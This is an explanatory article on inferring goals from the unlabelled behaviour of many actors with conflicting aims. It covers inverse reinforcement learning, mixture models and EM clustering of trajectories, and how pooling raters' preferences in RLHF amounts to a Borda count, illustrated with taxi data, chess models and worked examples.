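# Inferring goals from the behaviour of many actors with conflicting aims

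## The problem of learning goals from unlabelled behaviour

Inferring goals from behaviour means working out what people or machines are trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The main formal version of this task in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function represents someone's goals by giving situations and actions numerical scores. Most early methods assumed that a single goal explained all the data, but this is rarely true of large collections of behaviour. Drivers who share a road have different destinations, the people who wrote the text used to train language models had different motives, and usually no one has recorded who wanted what.

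Taxi logs illustrate the difficulty. *Taxi Service Trajectory* (2015), a dataset in the public repository of the University of California, Irvine, covers 1,710,671 trips by the 442 taxis then running in Porto, Portugal. Each trip has nine fields, including a driver identifier, the start time, how the passenger found the cab, and a GPS position for every 15 seconds of driving. The last position gives the destination. No field gives the reason for the route. The driver might dislike hills, be following the passenger's instructions, or not know a quicker way.

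Drivers' reasons for choosing a route vary a good deal. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. It also reports a survey in which 21 students who drove regularly chose among seven routes between two familiar places, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than eight votes under any condition, and 15 students changed their choice with the conditions. Eight liked routes through unfamiliar areas and nine disliked them. The survey is small and records what students said they would do, so it is better evidence that preferences differ than of how much they differ. A driver who misses the fastest route may have wanted something else or misjudged the traffic, and the route alone doesn't show which.

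### Goal, identity and competence

An actor is a person or agent whose behaviour is in the data, and a trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions. A dataset of trajectories can lack labels for what the actor wanted, labels for who the actor was, or any measure of competence, meaning how reliably the actor chose actions that served the actor's own goal. Researchers use "unlabelled" for several combinations of these gaps, and which combination a dataset has affects what a method can do.

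Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that can observe many human drivers with various preferences and destinations. They call the trajectories unlabelled because goals and rewards are absent. The drivers' levels of expertise are also unknown. But every trajectory carries an identifier for the agent that produced it. The method relies heavily on this identifier to fit one set of preferences to each agent and hold it fixed across all of that agent's trajectories, so every trip by a driver provides evidence about the same preferences.

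*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) starts from trajectories with no labels of any kind and an unknown number of goals. The learner has to decide which trajectories belong together and infer the goal behind each group. The method relies on the strong assumption that each trajectory comes from an optimal policy for one of the goals.

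An identity label helps only while the actor's goal stays the same. A Porto taxi driver keeps the same identifier all day, but the destination changes with each passenger. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handled this by separating the destination from the driver's route preferences. Using GPS traces of about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, they let the destination vary by trip but assumed that all the drivers chose routes using the same weights on road type, speed, lanes and turns. The predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. This result measures how well the model predicts routes, and does not show that any one of the 25 drivers had the preferences in the fitted weights.

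Competence is the hardest of the three to find in a log. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) uses GPS data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China, which includes each taxi's identifier, location, speed and whether it had a passenger. The data doesn't record skill, so the paper ranks drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger. This proxy is sensible, but it assumes that every driver wants the most fares. A driver who prefers a quiet district close to home is ranked as a bad driver, when they may just have a different goal.

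*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite tradeoff. It assumes one true reward function and several known demonstrators of unequal skill, and someone must give its method an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour.

| Data or method | Who acted | What they wanted | How well they acted |
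|---|---|---|---|
| UCI taxi logs from Porto | Known | Destination known, reasons for the route unknown | Unknown |
| Filos and colleagues | Known | Unknown | Unknown; noisy choice by assumption |
| Mone and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown, as is the number of goals | Optimal by assumption |
| Kim and colleagues | Known | Unknown, but the same for everyone | Upper limit on shortfall given in advance |

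### From a route to a reward function

To apply IRL to a log, researchers first convert it into situations and actions. For Porto, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats 292,604 road segments as the situations and 594,933 turns at junctions as the actions, and keeps 19,359 trips after filtering. A trajectory is then a list of segments and turns.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here it would give the chance that a driver on a certain street turns left at the end of it. Rewards arrive step by step, and the formal models usually count later ones for less. If *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later and so on, the discounted total is

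*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value of an action in a situation, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the discounted total that an actor can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following some policy from then on. A turn can therefore have a high value although the next street is slow, because it leads to a fast one.

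Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

### Noisy choice

Real actors make mistakes, and a method that allowed for none would have to read each wrong turn as a wish. The standard remedy is to suppose that better actions are more probable but not certain. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

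*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/*T*)

The sum in the denominator runs over every action *b* open to the actor in that situation, so that the probabilities add up to one. The temperature *T* sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. The actor almost always takes the best action when *T* is near zero, and chooses almost at random when *T* is very high. Many papers use the inverse, β = 1/*T*, and call it the "rationality coefficient", so a large β means the actor reliably chooses the best action.

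The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Pitis also sets out two conditions that, with three or more actions, only this exponential formula meets. The odds between any two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer, and a better action must always get a higher probability. The first condition fails when some options are nearly identical. For example, the formula predicts too much combined traffic on two almost identical roads along a river. Pitis offers the conditions as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as evidence that people choose this way.

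A second justification needs weaker assumptions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who settles for a satisfactory reward on average. It models the person's choices with the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds no further assumption and gives the same exponential form.

Neither argument determines what the temperature should be. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian IRL methods, which assign a probability to each candidate reward function, require designers to set it by hand. In the paper's tests on small grid worlds, slightly underestimating the actor's competence seemed to work better than overestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also reports that overestimates are particularly harmful. A plausible reason is that a learner that assumes near-perfect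 choices must change its estimate of the goal to account for every mistake.

### Walkers at a fork

In a small artificial example, actors walk along a path that repeatedly forks left and right. The two branches rejoin after each fork, so no choice affects what comes later. Some actors want what lies on the left and others what lies on the right, and each values their preferred side one unit more than the other.

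Because the branches rejoin, all future rewards are the same whichever way the actor goes, and they cancel out of the formula. Only the one unit remains. At a temperature of 1, the probability of taking the preferred side is exp(1)/(exp(1) + exp(0)), or 2.718/3.718, which is 0.73. A left-seeker therefore goes left at 73% of forks and right at 27%, and a right-seeker does the reverse. (With only two branches Pitis's conditions would permit other formulas too, so 0.73 is a product of the modelling choice.)

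Halving the temperature raises the probability of turning to the preferred side to 0.88, while doubling it lowers the probability to 0.62. But an actor at the original temperature also reaches 0.88 if the preferred side is worth two units, so nobody could tell from the turns alone whether an actor wants the left side twice as much or is merely more careful.

Now suppose that a log contains the turns and nothing about who sought what. The actor's aim is then a latent variable: a quantity that shaped the data but does not appear in it. A model that treats each walk as the product of one of several unrecorded sources is a mixture model. In this case there are two sources, and the probability of seeing a certain walk is

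(share of left-seekers) × *P*(walk | left-seeker) + (share of right-seekers) × *P*(walk | right-seeker)

The posterior is the probability that a walk came from a left-seeker, given its turns. It starts at the share of left-seekers in the population, and Bayes' rule determines how much it rises with each left turn and falls with each right turn. One left turn is weak evidence, since right-seekers also go left at more than a quarter of forks. A long walk is far better evidence, and so are many short walks labelled as coming from one actor with a constant aim.

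### Which goals to infer and which to pursue

With enough walks, a learner might estimate the share of left-seekers closely and sort most of the walkers correctly. This would identify which goals produced the behaviour, but not what the learner itself ought to do at a fork.

Inferring an actor's goal is different from adopting it, even when there is only one actor. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot could learn from watching a person's mornings that the person wants coffee, but that nobody wants the robot to want coffee itself. The paper instead gives the robot a fixed objective, to maximize the person's reward, and the robot learns more about that reward as it watches. This works because the model contains only one person and the designers have decided in advance that the robot will serve that person. The paper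 mentions groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension.

Designers differ on whether a learner should adopt the goals of the actors it observes. In one test by Filos and colleagues, simulated cars leave a roundabout at the first or second exit, while the learner must take the third. It learns from the other cars' behaviour without adopting their destinations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by contrast, states the aim of offering routes that best reflect travellers' own preferences. A city planner could use the same inferred preferences to keep through traffic out of residential streets, and the inference would be just as accurate.

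*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself settle what a machine ought to do, because these are facts about people, and people can be mistaken. IRL does not avoid this problem, because someone must still decide whose behaviour to include in the data and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Those are moral decisions, made before any inference starts. A learner could also infer people's views on whose goals should count, which would be useful, but those views would conflict too, and someone would have to decide how to weigh them.

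Conflict is also easy to mistake for error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train language models on people's comparisons of possible answers. These methods commonly treat disagreement as noise around one shared judgement. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really do disagree, fitting one score to all of them in effect combines their preferences by some rule, and that the training objective alone cannot settle whether that rule is good.

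Suppose 60% of the walkers want to go left, and a learner that has inferred this proportion exactly now steers a cart that must carry everyone down the same branch. It could follow the majority at every fork, or go right at four forks in ten so that each group gets its share. It could also weigh the walkers by how much each of them cares, but their turns don't show this, because a walker who usually turns left may have a strong desire to go left or a weaker one that they act on more consistently.

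## What happens when many actors are treated as one

Suppose that 70% of the walkers at the forks are left-seekers and 30% are right-seekers, and that a learner assumes one kind of walker produced the whole log. Left-seekers turn left at 73% of forks and right-seekers at 27%, so the share of left turns is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592

At a temperature of 1, the noisy-choice formula turns these odds into a reward difference of ln(0.592/0.408), or 0.37. The learner's estimate is therefore that walkers value the left side 0.37 units more than the right, although each walker prefers one side by a full unit. The estimate is also slightly below the average preference of 0.4. More data would only bring it closer to 0.37.

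A policy that imitates the pooled log goes left at 59% of forks. Over a hundred forks it turns left about 59 times, far less often than a left-seeker and far more often than a right-seeker. On shorter walks the difference is still plain. Five or six left turns in ten make up 46% of the imitator's walks, but only 20% of the walks in the log. (This applies to a policy that looks only at the current fork. One that also used the earlier turns could work out which kind of walker it was continuing.)

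The fitted reward would also match a crowd in which every walker preferred the left side by one unit but chose at a temperature of about 2.7, since those walkers would also turn left 59% of the time. With only one turn per walker, nobody could tell whether the walkers chose carelessly or wanted different things.

The difference matters once the learner acts on what it has inferred. Suppose it always goes left because the fitted reward is higher there. Members of the careless crowd reach their preferred side 59% of the time on their own and every time with the learner. The divided crowd does slightly better without the learner. Its members reach their preferred side 73% of the time on their own, but only 70% of the time with the learner, because it satisfies only the left-seekers.

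### Shared goals and independent errors

Chess players nearly all want to win, so their games show what can happen when a model learns from many people who share a goal. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively, and saw the moves and results but no ratings. In matches against the chess engine Stockfish, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass its players.

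The gain depended on how the models picked their moves. A model that samples moves in the proportions it has learned makes the players' blunders as often as they did. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best player in the data if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest. The two models overtook their players at a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. This temperature applies to the model's output, not to the players' choices.

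Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six blunders, each with a 10% chance. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time, because it in effect takes a vote among the players. The actual improvement was smaller. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised agreement with Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions.

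Voting removes errors only if the players make different ones. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions were less varied in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. This would explain why the third model failed, although the evidence comes from three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions.

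Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the condition more directly. They simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their learned probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert. If most experts share a misconception, the most probable answer is wrong, but they found that a model could still beat every expert if the experts wrote more about the subjects they knew.

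Pooling can also hurt performance when the actors share a goal. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a chess model on the games of individual grandmasters. They combined five of the copies with a router, a small network that decides which copies to use for each move. The combination outperformed a model trained on all the grandmasters' games together. It also outperformed combinations whose parts were trained on random portions of the same games, so the advantage came from separating the games by player, not just from having several parts. Frisoni and colleagues think pooling blurs distinct styles and suppresses rare but effective moves. The models played only against low-level versions of Stockfish, and the individual copies made illegal moves in 13–22% of games, so the result may not carry over to strong play.

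At the fork, taking the most common action turns a 59% preference for left into always going left. This step mostly discards blunders in chess, but here it discards the turns to the right, 54% of which were made by right-seekers who got what they wanted.

### Conflicting goals and the Borda count

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model that scores each answer, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual fitting formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is the noisy-choice formula with two options and one set of scores for everyone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's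 comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when there is hidden context, the scores fitted by this procedure rank answers by their Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

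Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores rank answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for every answer. Real reward models learn from sparse data and must generalize to new answers, so their scores follow this order only approximately.

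Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The table adds numbers to this example, assuming that 80% of the raters are richer students, that each rater always picks the answer they value more, and that the chatbot has three possible answers.

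| Answer | Value to richer students (80%) | Value to poorer students (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Every rater prefers essay advice to campus visits, and 80% prefer it to Pell Grants, so its Borda count is 0.9. The grant answer wins only 20% of its comparisons with either rival. It has the highest average value but the lowest Borda count, so training would steer the chatbot away from it. Raising its value to poorer students from 20 to 200 would not change its Borda count, because they already choose it every time.

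The Borda count can rank an answer first even when most raters prefer a different one. Suppose 55% of raters rank a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and a cautious one last, while the other 45% prefer balanced, then cautious, then blunt. The blunt answer wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival. The balanced answer wins 45% against the blunt one and 100% against the cautious one. Its average of 72.5% is the highest, so the Borda count ranks it first.

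This outcome could easily change. If the cautious answer were not among the candidates, the blunt one would win. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often generate many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix of candidates is partly accidental. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55% falsely ranked the balanced answer last, its Borda count would fall to 0.45 and the blunt answer would win.

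Developers can use a different rule, sometimes without realizing it. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the raters' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win and would choose the blunt answer. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that approximate Copeland and another voting rule, so developers can choose the rule deliberately.

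Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless if each answer's value varies around its average independently and in the same way, apart from some unusual distributions. The fitted scores then rank answers by average value. Random slips can meet this condition, but the students' values do not, because everyone agrees on the value of essay advice while the value of the grant answer ranges from 1 to 20. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has.

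Gölz and colleagues calculated how much satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case, with satisfaction scaled from 0 to 1. If each rater makes one comparison and the raters' rationality coefficient β is large, meaning that they choose reliably, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best achievable average, or a fifth when β = 10. RLHF can guarantee at most about half of that. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because always picking the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

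### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another fits probabilities over a fixed set of score levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

They tested the method on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. Their measure, *r*², is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from hidden context. The mean-and-variance version gave an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. This drop revealed the mixture, even though the method had no data on which instructions each rater had followed.

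The spread of estimated scores can also guide the choice between answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the version with fixed score levels and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated scores, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy at picking helpful answers to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

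This caution suits cases where some raters see serious harm in an answer. It would not help the poorer students in the table, because the lowest value anyone gives the grant answer is 1, so that answer would still come last. The spread of values shows that raters disagree about grants, but it doesn't show who needs the information.

### Separate rewards for separate people

Another response is to stop looking for one score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this with a simple example. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled model learns to be direct and serves the 40% badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much personalizing can help. If two equally large groups each value only their own favourite answer,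 any policy that treats everyone alike gives half the possible satisfaction, while a policy that knows each user's group gives all of it.

Brodkey and colleagues also used people's ratings of four coffees to test a method for groups that are known and may overlap. They simulated one comparison per person. The worst-served group under a pooled method would have got 28% more satisfaction from the single policy that was best for it. Under their method, this shortfall was 8%. Pooling therefore reduced that group's satisfaction, but by far less than in the theoretical worst case.

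Results for individual users are more mixed. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them with simulated users. Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. It helped little on summaries of Reddit posts, where each of the five raters agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. In another dataset, one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model predicted this user's preferences well, but the pooled model did not. However, training on individual preferences lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by as much as 20%.

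In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from pairs of good answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's stated needs. They trained several personalized reward models and an ordinary pooled one. On lifestyle questions, the pooled model scored 57.5%, two personalized methods scored about 67%, and another scored 49%, no better than guessing. On arts questions, no personalized method clearly beat the pooled model. The dataset has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from a user's past choices at a disadvantage. Adding a user's raw history to general-purpose reward models made them less accurate, but first turning the history into a list of likely needs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

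### The case for pooling

Separating people takes data that developers often lack. Gölz and colleagues note that if each anonymous rater makes only one comparison, developers cannot sort raters into clusters and fit a reward to each cluster. Even with known groups, the main term in Brodkey and colleagues' error bound is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population.

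*Matilda* (2026) describes a chess system that can adapt to individual human players. Fitting it to a new player's first ten moves made it 0.79% worse than no fitting at all. It broke even at about 60 moves and was 0.94% better after 500. Starting from the average of players with similar ratings made it 0.81% better with no fitting, so pooling similar players can help almost as much as hundreds of moves from one person. Methods that infer the groups from behaviour try to get this benefit without labels.

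Sometimes people also want a compromise. The passengers in the shared cart at the fork must all take the same route, and a public notice has one wording for all its readers. The Borda count favours options that few people strongly oppose, which can be useful in such cases, although Halpern and colleagues note the old complaint that it rewards blandness. Giving more weight to strong feelings is also risky, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

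Whether to pool ratings also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence about a standard from raters who have a right to help set it. Averaging makes sense when raters judge whether a medical answer is accurate, because a dissenter is probably mistaken. But a rater who disagrees about what a community finds offensive may be reporting a real difference, which averaging hides.

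Even simple rating errors do not always cancel out when ratings are pooled. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, when rating how harmful prompts are, the most inconsistent raters were systematically more permissive than the most consistent ones. Using only the consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. A model trained on the pooled ratings would learn some of this permissiveness as if it were a shared value, and a personalized model could learn it as if it were a sincere minority view.

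## Sorting demonstrations by the goal behind them

Sorting a mixed log of trajectories by goal is a circular problem, because fitting a reward function to each group requires knowing the groups, which in turn requires knowing the reward functions. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) start with a guess at the reward functions, sort the trajectories by that guess, refit the reward functions to the sorted trajectories, and repeat. Their examples include a driver who heads carefully to the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next, and surveillance software that would class people as normal or threatening by the intentions it inferred.

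### What a single walk reveals

Bayes' rule does the sorting. Suppose that left-seekers and right-seekers are equally common at the forks and, at a temperature of 1, take their preferred side with probability 0.731 as before. Each left turn then multiplies the odds of the left goal by 0.731/0.269, or 2.72, and each right turn divides them by the same number. For a walker who turns left three times in a row,

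*P*(left goal | three left turns) = (0.5 × 0.731³) / (0.5 × 0.731³ + 0.5 × 0.269³) = 0.95

Most short walks are less informative. Only 39% of left-seekers would turn left at all three forks. The most common result, at 43%, is two left turns and one right. This gives a posterior of 0.73, the same as a single left turn, because the right turn cancels one of the left turns. A learner that assigned every walk to the likelier goal would be right 82% of the time with three forks and 95% of the time with 11.

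Noisier walkers are harder to sort. At a temperature of 2, each left turn multiplies the odds by only 1.65, so three in a row give a posterior of 0.82, and it takes six to reach 0.95. Rare goals also need more evidence. If only one walker in ten seeks the left, three left turns give a posterior of 0.69.

### Guess, sort, refit

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues learned the reward functions with expectation-maximization (EM), a method for fitting models when some of the data is missing, in this case the goal labels. The user picks the number of goals, *K*, and the algorithm starts with *K* random reward functions θ₁ … θ*ₖ* and a guess at the share ρ of trajectories that belongs to each. It then alternates between two steps.

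The E-step (for "expectation") computes the posterior of each goal *j* for each trajectory *i*:

*z*(*i*, *j*) = ρ*ⱼ* ∏ π*ⱼ*(*a* | *s*) / Σ*ₗ* ρ*ₗ* ∏ π*ₗ*(*a* | *s*)

Here π*ⱼ* is the noisy-choice policy for reward function *j*. The products run over every situation and action in the trajectory, and the sum runs over all *K* goals. This is the same calculation as for the walker with three left turns.

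The M-step (for "maximization") updates the shares and the reward functions for all *N* trajectories:

new ρ*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *z*(*i*, *j*) / *N*

new θ*ⱼ* = the θ that maximizes Σ*ᵢ* *z*(*i*, *j*) log *P*(trajectory *i* | θ)

The second formula is ordinary single-goal IRL with weighted trajectories. A trajectory with a posterior of 0.95 for the left goal counts as 0.95 of a trajectory when the algorithm refits the left reward, and as 0.05 of one when it refits the right reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wrote each reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a square contains a puddle. They adjusted the feature weights by gradient ascent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that makes the trajectories more probable.

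To illustrate the loop, suppose there are four walks of ten forks each, with 8, 7, 3 and 2 left turns. The algorithm starts with a weak guess: under goal A, the left side is worth 0.2 units more than the right, and under goal B it is worth 0.2 units less.

| Round | Posterior of goal A for the walk with 8 left turns | Posterior of goal A for the walk with 7 left turns | Refitted preference for the left under goal A |
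|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 1.08 |

The other two walks and goal B mirror these numbers, and the preference settles at about 1.08. A learner that pooled the four walks would count 20 left turns out of 40 and conclude that nobody preferred either direction.

But the starting guess matters. If goals A and B start out identical, every walk has the same posterior, both refits give a preference of zero, and the loop stops with a result no better than pooling.

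### Tests with puddles and traffic

In one test by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, two simulated experts crossed a five-by-five grid to reach a goal. One avoided puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm received 12 unlabelled trajectories, five from the first expert and seven from the second, and could infer up to five goals. It produced five policies, three of which were copies of the other two, and grouped the unambiguous trajectories correctly. One path by the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and the algorithm gave it a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider.

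The fitting procedure readily infers a preference from what may be a coincidence. In an example with a single path, the walker reached the goal by a shortest route that missed the puddles. There were many equally short routes, so the walker might have missed the puddles by luck, but the fitted reward marked them as undesirable because this made the observed path more probable.

A harder test used a highway simulator. One person drove in four styles, which combined avoiding or hitting other cars with avoiding or accepting trips off the road. After clustering these drives, the algorithm watched a new one in the style that avoided collisions but accepted going off the road, and then had to drive in a way that suited that driver. It computed the posterior of each goal and acted on the average reward:

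*r*(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ⱼ* *P*(goal *j* | new drive) × *r**ⱼ*(*s*, *a*)

For the walker with three left turns, this average is 0.9 units higher for the left (0.95 − 0.05). Acting on it gives the best expected result for a driver whose goal is uncertain, as long as all the rewards use the same scale. The algorithm did better using the clusters than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives.

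The rule serves whoever produced the new drive, so for a driver who liked hitting cars it would choose collisions.

### Finding a good starting point

EM improves its starting guess in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proposed a better starting guess in *LiMIIRL*. Their method adds up the features along each trajectory and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group trajectories with similar totals. It then gives each group a reward, either by fitting one with IRL or by using the group's average feature totals as the reward weights. EM starts from these groups and rewards. Mone and colleagues also cluster behaviour before learning rewards.

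This works best when trajectories with different goals have clearly different feature totals. Left-seekers average 7.3 left turns in ten forks and right-seekers average 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the groups overlap only a little. Over three forks, the averages are 2.2 and 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the groups overlap a lot.

Snoswell and colleagues state the condition precisely. Most of the trajectories that a goal can produce must be typical of it. A typical trajectory τ, with feature totals φ(τ), must separate other typical trajectories *a* of the same goal from any trajectory *b* that the goal cannot produce:

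φ(τ) · (φ(*a*) − φ(*b*)) ≥ *d*

for some positive margin *d*. The dot multiplies matching features and adds up the results. Atypical trajectories may break this rule, but only by a limited amount.

Under these conditions, they prove that the first round of EM changes the posteriors of a trajectory by no more than this on average:

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(*K* − 1)/(β + *K* − 1)

Here δ is the largest share of misplaced or atypical demonstrations in any cluster, and β (not the rationality coefficient) grows exponentially with the margin. For three goals, with δ = 0.05 and β = 100, the limit is 0.14 on a scale that goes up to 2. This guarantees that EM starts close to a point where it would stop, but not that the rewards found there are the true ones.

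To measure that, researchers need test problems with known goals and a way to match learned rewards to true ones, even though there may be more of one than the other. Snoswell and colleagues calculate how much value an actor with each true reward would lose by following the best policy for each learned reward. They then divide each true goal's share among the learned goals to minimise the total loss. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories to several shops.

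Suppose 70% of walkers seek the left, but the learner estimates 50%. The match with the smallest total loss pairs 20% of the walkers, all left-seekers, with the right-seeking reward. Each of them loses one unit per fork, so the score is 0.2 per fork, where zero is perfect. If the learner instead split the left-seekers into two identical groups whose shares added up to 70%, the score would be zero.

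Snoswell and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where agents crossed from one side to the other and each preferred one of three types of ground. The learner received 100 trajectories in each world. The misfit in the table is the negative log-likelihood of new trajectories, and lower is better in every column.

| Starting point | EM rounds | Misfit to new data | Clustering error | Reward error |
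|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, with fitted rewards | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, with average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True goal labels | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Starting from clusters worked about as well as having the true labels. The random start predicted new trajectories almost as well, but its reward error was nearly twice as large. A model's fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right goals, and with real data researchers usually have little other evidence.

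When Snoswell and colleagues applied the method to the Porto taxi trips, they described roads by type, number of lanes and part of the city. An automatic clustering method suggested about three groups. In each of eight runs, they trained on 1,000 trips and tested on 8,000. Starting from clusters with fitted rewards cut the training time from 198 minutes to 68. Starting from average features raised it to 243 minutes, which they attribute to poor separation between the clusters. The trained models predicted new trips about equally well from all the starting points.

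They report that 85–90% of the drivers preferred higher speed limits, while the remaining groups preferred other kinds of road or the eastern suburbs. These figures are actually shares of trips, because the method sorts trips without using driver identifiers. Without the drivers' reasons, nobody can check whether the groups match real purposes.

Snoswell and colleagues also tried the warm start with a method that knows which agent produced each trajectory and sorts agents instead of trajectories. The warm start did not significantly improve the results. They suggest that the identity labels may already have removed much of the variation that makes clustering difficult, or that the test, with only two goals, was too easy.

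### Choosing the number of goals

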